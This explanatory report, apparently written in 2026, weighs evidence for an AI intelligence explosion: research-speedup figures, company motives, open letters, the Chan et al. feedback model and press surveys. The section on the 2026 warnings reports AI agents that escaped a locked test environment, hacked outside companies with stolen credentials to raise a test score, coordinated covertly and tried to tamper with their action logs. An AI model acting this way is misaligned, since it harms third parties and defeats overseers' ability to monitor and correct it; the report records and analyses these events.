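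The calculation overstates the acceleration in some ways. People still have to supervise the work Claude leads. A quarter of the tasks may take up less than a quarter of the time. Some of those tasks may never have delayed anything, because the team was waiting for chips to finish an experiment. Claude also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years, but the fixes did not bring the company's next model forward by four years.

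In other ways the calculation is too mean. At least 64% of the work is at the "collaborates" level, and the simple version assumes that Claude's help there saves no time. If the remaining 10% goes no faster, the result depends a great deal on how much time one thinks the help saves:

| Work that Claude leads takes | Work on which it collaborates takes | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| no time | as long as before | 1.35 times |
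| a third as long | four-fifths as long | 1.4 times |
| no time | half as long | 2.4 times |

When a task takes almost no effort, a company can do much more of it. A team that can try twenty ideas instead of two may find a better one, and a calculation of time saved omits that benefit. Davidson's formula allows for it, and for 26% it gives a range of about 1.35 to 2.5.

The largest omission from the 1.35 figure is feedback, the subject of a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and co-authors. A company that works 1.35 times as fast gets its next model sooner, and that model may lead more of the work. Good's argument is about whether the speedup keeps growing, which a figure for a single moment doesn't measure.

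OpenAI's most quoted figure is that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A workday here is eight hours, so 3.1 of them come to about 25 hours, roughly what each researcher would use by running one agent day and night. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

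OpenAI's other data suggest the same limit that Anthropic found. Over the previous six months, somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that it also had far more computing power than in 2025. It expected overall progress to lag behind its own figures.

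### Is progress getting faster?

These numbers all describe the work that goes into AI, but an explosion depends on whether better models come out faster. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model on 22 September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Ten days earlier, Amodei had written that AI was advancing "drastically faster" because of AI.

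The two statements can both be true. Research could be going 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, which many people would call drastic. Or it might have doubled in speed for a few weeks in the summer, too briefly for the company to call the change sustained. But someone who read only Amodei's essay would probably have imagined a larger speedup, and far fewer people read the system card. A figure below two is also compatible with *AI 2027*, in which AI makes work on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026.

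Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft engineer, went further that month in an analysis titled "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" On his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on tasks its researchers gave them rose between January and July. Both could be true, because a model may become more useful on everyday jobs without getting better at the hardest research.

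Results could stay flat or steady even if AI is helping. If each new improvement is a third harder to find than the last, a company needs to work a third faster just to stay on trend, and a speed-up of 1.35 would be barely more than enough. Hanson made a related point about computer hardware in 1998. On this evidence, the companies' feedback loop exists, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to cause runaway acceleration.

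### Hype, or a bid for friendly rules

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating to attract investors and of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. The evidence for the first accusation starts with Anthropic's finances. In June 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported the warning alongside the company's valuation of almost $1 trillion and its plans to sell shares to the public. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Only a machine that can do a large part of all human work could earn that much, so a forecast of very fast progress supports the valuation.

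Reporters had become wary by then. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (April 2026) described many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful remarks about the future, and reported that nearly 600,000 people had read his singularity essay. Quartz called an earlier essay by Amodei a "positioning statement". Tom's Hardware questioned how much of the June warning was bluster, since Anthropic had called its Mythos model too powerful for public release only weeks earlier.

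The texts give mixed evidence. A company that only wanted to impress investors would not have admitted that its eightfold figure was an overstatement, or that its agents needed help with more than half of their longer successful tasks. But Anthropic put the 64% result for research judgement in a chart and the 20% result in a footnote, which is a mild form of advertising that scientists also use.

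OpenAI had named September as its deadline for creating an automated research intern nearly a year before it announced its success. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* observed that the announcement came one day after the company acknowledged another case of misbehaving agents. The announcement could have been a convenient distraction, but the earlier deadline makes the timing weaker evidence of that than it looks. Altman and Amodei had also both discussed the dangers of superhuman AI before they had anything to sell, so they did not invent their worries for the stock market.

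The best-known accusation about regulation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI. In October 2025, after Clark published an essay on his fear of the technology, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its interests. He said the company had caused a frenzy of state laws that were hurting start-ups. Anthropic had just supported a California law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans. Amodei answered that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it mostly burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals.

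On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a much more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one.

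Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, called the plan "Skynet with a press office". He argued that only the incumbents could afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times had objected in September that Amodei wanted to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies".

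Le Pogam has a point about companies that are about to reach the frontier, since they would face the full burden of the rules just as they became a threat. The speed limit would also tend to preserve the current ranking, because a leader who is two months ahead would still be two months ahead after everyone had waited 75 days. Amodei himself presented a coordinated slowdown as compatible with American companies keeping their commercial advantage, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. He also acknowledged that rivals would need government support for some kinds of coordination, because the law makes it difficult. Competition law exists partly because leading companies can benefit from agreeing to hold back.

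But other parts of his proposal don't fit the accusation well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, that states could add stricter rules, and that companies would remain liable for damages in court. Businesses seeking protection through a federal law usually want it to bar stricter state rules and shield them from liability. Regulators could also block Anthropic's own training runs.

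A company might still ask for a moderate law to head off a harsher one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. If Anthropic was hoping for friendlier treatment from Washington, it had little early success. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in June that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

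Karpf's criticism applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Karpf thought the head of the company that was winning the AI race should not set its pace. If one accepts that, the argument about motives matters less, because sincerity does not remove an executive's large financial interest.

### What the companies and their staff gave up

The companies' defenders can point to commercial sacrifices. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI thought its systems were unsafe at the time, but they do little to show that it expected an intelligence explosion, since any software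 company might hold back a product that attacks other people's computers, if only to avoid being sued.

OpenAI's own figures also suggest that restrictions can disrupt research less than they seem to. After it tightened security around the Astra model on 7 August, the share of chips running training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. But researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

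Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve later ones. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had not slowed down, and released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay was a real risk for Anthropic.

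Anthropic had begun selling its shares to the public that month at $83 each, and on the day it announced the delay they rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to Reuters figures quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading cannot show why people bought, and Amodei could not have known how they would react, but the rise makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice. Reuters also noted that 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei wanted the law to impose, and Diario TI reports that he described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

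Individual employees have given up more, relative to their wealth. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

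Marketing does not easily explain either decision. Both men probably believed what they said, and their opinions carry some weight because they had seen work inside the companies that outsiders had not. But their opinions do not show what their employers believed. The two men are also a selected sample, because colleagues who saw the same work and were not alarmed had no reason to resign.

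## The 2026 warnings to governments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents found a previously unknown software flaw that let them onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. None of these agents had improved themselves, so the attacks are good evidence that people can lose control of AI but almost no evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming. Politicians and reporters often treated the two as one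 subject.

### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the American government. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total passed 1,200 soon afterwards. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nearly a quarter, 267 people, withheld their names. The outside groups Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

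This appeal relied on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mass appeals of 2023 and 2025 had left out, but it did not use the phrase. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI then improving faster than anyone could understand or control. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

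The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although CNN reported that they had in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi complained that many opponents ignored this distinction. Altman made it easier to miss by saying on a podcast that day that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

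thezvi also took the letter as proof that many employees expected automated research to speed up soon and were terrified of the result. That claims too much. Somebody who gave a dangerous acceleration a 10% chance would have had good reason to sign, since the request was only for preparation. Signing was also cheap for most of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. It is still better evidence of what people in the industry believed than the 2023 statement on extinction, which named no cause.

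### "Maybe a year"

Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders announced a bipartisan discussion of AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi (2026), in *Scoop*), but NBC counted one Republican senator in the room (Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). The other speakers were to be Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

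Afterwards Hinton told reporters that AI was already designing better AI. "That's called recursive self-improvement", he said, and it would get out of control "unless we do something". Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) also reports that he called the July breach a "little Chernobyl". Hinton was describing AI that helps people build better AI, which does not meet the definition of recursive self-improvement Anthropic had used in June. That definition requires an AI system to build its successor with full autonomy, which had not yet happened.

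Hinton's "maybe a year" was a deadline for legislation. On the timing of superintelligence, he said only that many researchers now expected it within a few years. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report based on NBC's, combines the two answers in a single quotation, so that "maybe a year" directly follows the forecasts of superintelligence. The report gives the deadline correctly earlier, but anyone who read only the quotation would conclude that Hinton expected superintelligence in about a year.

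Representative Ted Lieu responded to the briefing by saying that a crazy science-fiction scenario had really just happened, and that people should control AI and not the reverse. He was presumably referring to the recent breach, in which machines had escaped and attacked a company but had not set off an intelligence explosion. Sanders saw a growing sense of urgency among his colleagues, but legislation in the Senate remained stalled.

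### The Security Council

A week later, on 23 September, France chaired a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. The council had discussed the subject in 2023 and 2024, but this time Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke at the meeting. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of AI companies as pleading for controls on their own technology "in order to save the world".

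Their requests were more modest. Amodei thought badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI" and wanted elected governments to make the most important decisions. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created, went further and called for the licensing of frontier models, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

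Reuters had introduced the meeting with warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves. But a European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said the meeting's main purpose was to draw attention to practical risks, and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war. Algorithms could do that even if they never improved. Amodei's requests would also all make sense to someone who expected AI to advance slowly.

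Delangue disagreed with the other two executives about the lesson of July. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", he told the council, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). His company had used a Chinese model for the defence because comparable American ones were more restricted, and he concluded that the world needed open-source AI more than ever. His company hosts such models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His argument works well for hacking, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software. It works less well for a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to others one by one.

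### Twenty-two authors

That comparison of viruses and vaccines comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the year's warnings. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They also include the economist Anton Korinek, who also works for Anthropic, and Dawn Song of Berkeley, who is a vice president at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity.

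Horvitz is the most surprising name on the paper because in 2009 he co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and suggested telling the public how unlikely it was. In 2026 he urged governments to make preparing for one an urgent priority. The paper is about the explosion itself, unlike the pause letter that his co-chair, Bart Selman, signed in 2023.

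Several of the other authors had been convinced for years. Tom Davidson built the takeoff model that Open Philanthropy published, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's June essay. The paper cites both men's work as evidence, so it is less independent than its long author list suggests.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. In this version of the feedback loop, the number of chips stays roughly fixed, so the research workforce grows only as AI systems become more capable or need less computing power to run.

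OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, so the AI workforce could be equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the few thousand people who do this work at the leading companies now.

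The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that it would run on all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers. If only one in a hundred of those chips were available, the central estimate would still be 200,000 researchers.

### How a year becomes five weeks

Having millions of researchers would not produce an explosion if good ideas became hard enough to find. Chan and colleagues express the contest between the two with a simple model, in which *A* is the quality of the software and

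growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. In 2023, Davidson put this ratio, the return to software research, at about 1.25.

The paper takes its values from a study of three fields of AI research, whose average gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

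4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. If *r* were exactly 1, software would go through fewer than four doublings in the same 17 months and become about 14 times better, instead of about 500 times.

The data cannot rule that out. The central estimates of *r* for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but an endnote gives 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, only the last of which is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from better hardware. In that case, the true *r* would be lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because the estimates leave out improvements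 made after a model's main training.

They are just as frank about the other obstacles:

| Obstacle | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Experiments need chips | If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must. |
| Training needs data | Text from the internet will not support even the current pace after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but less easily in biology. |
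| Some tasks may resist automation | In theory, fast enough automation elsewhere overcomes this. There are no data on which tasks would resist. |
| Some steps take time | There is no direct evidence. A training run can last three months or more. |

The 17-month calculation leaves out all four, and the last is probably the most serious omission. In the model, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A company whose training runs last three months would have to get nearly all of its progress at that stage from improving existing models or from much shorter runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how much progress either can produce.

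The five-week figure therefore illustrates what would happen if full automation arrived, *r* stayed near its central estimate and nothing else got in the way. The paper's overall conclusion is more cautious. AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close, and a "coherent pathway" to one fits the existing evidence. That evidence is thin enough for a theory to fit it easily, but it is also too thin to justify certainty that an explosion cannot happen.

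### Where mid-2028 comes from

The paper gives its only near date in one sentence, which cites "some tentative extrapolations" suggesting that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They are based on METR's time horizon, which Chan and colleagues say has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before.

If the best models of September 2026 could do tasks that take a person two working days, doublings every three months would bring that to 256 working days, or about a year, by mid-2028, 21 months later. If each doubling took four months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in April, the figure would be about three and a half months. At the older pace of seven months, it would be 16 days. The mid-2028 date would therefore still hold if the trend slowed modestly, but not if it returned to the seven-month pace.

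"Automate" is also a strong word for what METR measures, because its best-known time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A company whose AI completed half of its three-month projects would still need people to find out which ones had failed.

### What the authors asked for

The paper warns of three dangers. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and a government or company could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues then give policymakers three priorities:

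1. **Find out what is happening inside the companies.** Governments could require reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and could place independent auditors in the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations.
2. **Be able to steer or slow the process.** The options include safety conditions for further development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, ways to pause particular experiments in data centres, isolated networks for AI researchers, and international agreements that countries can verify.
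3. **Prepare society.** Governments would write emergency plans, strengthen defences against biological attacks and make sure that officials cannot use AI to escape legal limits.

The case for better data is the strongest, because it does not depend on believing the forecast. To estimate *r* properly, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and only the companies have those figures. Better data could show that the danger is small. Limits on progress are harder to justify in advance, and Chan and colleagues concede that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

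GovAI aimed its one-page summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, at "heads of government". The summary is blunter than the paper. It calls for urgently prioritising a "speed limit on capabilities growth", whereas the paper says policymakers "should consider" limits. It also refers to superintelligent systems that might escape "irreversibly", where the paper refers to highly capable ones.

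### Six reports of one paper

Journalists then shortened the argument further. For Axios, Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, covered the paper on the day it appeared, as did Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web. Reports followed in Korean, by 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, in Greek on Infocom, in Russian on MK.ru, and in Serbian, in Kurir's *NAUČNICI UPOZORAVAJU NA "EKSPLOZIJU INTELIGENCIJE"!*

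| Report | Headline or opening | Did the uncertainty survive? | Date for months-long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion" | Partly | None |
| Stan, The Next Web | Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion | Yes | Mid-2028, from "tentative extrapolations" |
| 정, Korean | Scholars: "Intelligence explosion, a threat to humanity" | Hardly | Mostly within two years |
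| Infocom, Greek | A "possible" intelligence explosion | Yes | None |
| MK.ru, Russian | The "godfathers" of AI call on politicians to act now | For the effects, but not for the date | By 2028 |
| Kurir, Serbian | Scientists warn of an "intelligence explosion"! | For the effects, but not for the date | By 2028 |

Near the top, Olson's article states that AI automating its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under the label "Reality check", the authors call this outcome far from certain, and Olson lists the obstacles. Infocom repeated those obstacles and credited Axios. The Korean report omitted them and said an explosion would follow if current trends continued.

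"By 2028" could mean six months earlier than "by mid-2028", but the loss of "tentative" matters more. The Russian and Serbian reports also add "fully" to the paper's sentence about AI automating these projects. The outlets probably did not make these changes independently. MK.ru and HotNews.ro's Romanian article *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* both relayed The Guardian, and Kurir's version, taken from a Croatian site, closely resembles theirs. Kurir also mistakenly wrote that one man could run millions of AI researchers, where the paper refers to a single "developer", meaning a company.

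None of the six reports led with the possibility that a year of AI progress may in future take only five weeks. A Chinese financial site put it in the headline (董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*) and gave the conditions much later in the article. Six reports and a few extras are too few to show how the press in general covered the forecast, but they do show which words were dropped first.

### What governments answered

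President Trump had stated his position before the paper came out. Within two days of Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* also quotes him as refusing to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

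He thus agreed with the forecasters that AI would change the world enormously, but rejected their conclusion that somebody should restrain it. The next day at the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could hold the same view, so opposing a global regulator does not mean rejecting the forecast.

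Other governments were more receptive to rules. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency procedures, and France called for an international framework. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for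 internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

Neither measure was probably a reply to the September paper, since the dialogue came three days before it and the accord only one day after. Both used the forecasters' word "superintelligence", but their provisions fit the July break-ins much better than they fit the forecasts. Even a government that expected AI to improve slowly for fifty years would want a hotline to use when another country's agents attacked its hospitals, and auditors in a company whose agents had escaped.

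The reported terms of the accord and the dialogue overlap somewhat with the recommendations of Chan and colleagues, who also called for auditors and the sharing of incidents. But the terms include none of the measures that make sense only if the forecast might be right: reporting how much research AI does, limiting how fast capabilities may rise, and being able to pause automated research.

Researchers had not given governments a united view either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the AI companies. The company staff see more of the automation, but they also work where belief in explosive growth is common and profitable, and 25 interviews cannot show which of these explains the difference. The September paper does not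 fit this division neatly, because most of its authors work at universities or research institutes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is the best-known sceptic of the three, was not one of its authors.

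## What press studies and surveys measured

Besides six news reports and 25 interviews, researchers have analysed millions of newspaper articles and surveyed thousands of people. Most measured attitudes to AI in general, and only a few results concern an intelligence explosion.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, later studied how one newspaper had covered his field. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, started with every article The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. They proceeded like this:

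1. They searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000 that mentioned AI.
2. They paid three crowd workers 15 cents each to read a paragraph, rate its optimism or pessimism and tick any hopes or concerns it expressed.
3. They counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one worker had ticked that concern for at least one paragraph.

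Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI grew sharply from late 2009, after the revival of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Horvitz's own panel. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

That last result depends on very little text. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, about eight a year, so the figure for the 1980s probably comes from a handful of articles. Counting a paragraph when only one worker had ticked it also let in mistakes. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. The rule was still reasonable, because requiring two ticks would have missed 41% of the genuine cases. They also found a similar rise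 in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, which makes the recent part of the trend more believable.

The workers could also choose a good or a bad singularity as a category, but Fast and Horvitz mention neither in their discussion of trends. The "losing control" category covered anything like Skynet, so it could include articles about a machine that escapes, even if they didn't suggest that it improves itself.

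### Coverage after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning, and who was warning about what. Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles with such language therefore rose nearly twelvefold, mostly because of the overall growth in AI coverage.

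Coverage of AI risk also grew in the business press. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of The Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. These figures don't measure how often the newspaper discussed superintelligence, because an investor's idea of AI risk can include a new regulation or a failed product.

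*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified the harms reported in English-language AI articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 50.6% described harm to society, such as lost jobs or election lies, and 7.24% described a threat to humanity's existence. Articles describing an existential threat made up less than 3% of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample. This category also included articles about AI systems starting wars, so articles about self-improving machines were presumably rarer.

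These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and it often disagreed with the human coders about the category. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls. But a smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), found a similar pattern. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term ones, and most articles made no central argument about risk. Newspapers in 2023 therefore wrote about much more than extinction, although a reader who saw only the front pages might reasonably have thought otherwise.

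Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential threats somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles about harm compared with 6.8%. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found a related difference within the United States. In coverage of AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Both studies used the same news database and the same months, so the second adds less support than a fresh sample would.

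Negative coverage of AI may also reflect a press that is negative in general. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the lesson conveyed by each of 8,924 AI articles. The share of articles with a cautionary lesson was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. But North American news was also more negative overall. An estimated 33.1% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of its articles on other subjects. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the gap shrank to 5 points. Their articles end in September 2024, so the study doesn't cover the press's reaction to the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

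Researchers disagree about whether reporters spread AI companies' hype. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about future AI at face value. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found more critical reporting than people had assumed, although the newspapers often treated AI's advance as inevitable. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a reporter can distrust a company's motives and still assume that much more powerful machines are coming, which is the first claim in an intelligence-explosion forecast.

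### What AI researchers think of the argument

Müller and Bostrom, and later Etzioni, had asked when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". According to the argument they were shown, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The argument added that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

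AI Impacts sent its surveys to people who had published at leading AI conferences, and put this question to only some of those who replied:

| Survey | Replies to the whole survey | Response rate | View of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | About half gave it at least an "about even" chance |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The median answer was "about even" |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | A small majority gave it at least an "about even" chance |

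In 2016, 29% of the AI researchers surveyed thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be right, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Opinion changed little over the next seven years, even though ChatGPT was released and researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI moved much earlier. The surveys show that AI researchers as a group neither dismiss nor expect an intelligence explosion.

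The question also covers only what would follow if AI did nearly all research, so a researcher who thinks this will take two centuries can still call the argument correct. It defines the explosion by pace and sets no level of intelligence. Another question in 2016 did set one, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. People who find the feedback loop plausible do not necessarily expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI.

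Low response rates, such as the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey, leave room for bias. AI Impacts reduced one source of bias in its own survey by not describing the subject in detail in its invitations.

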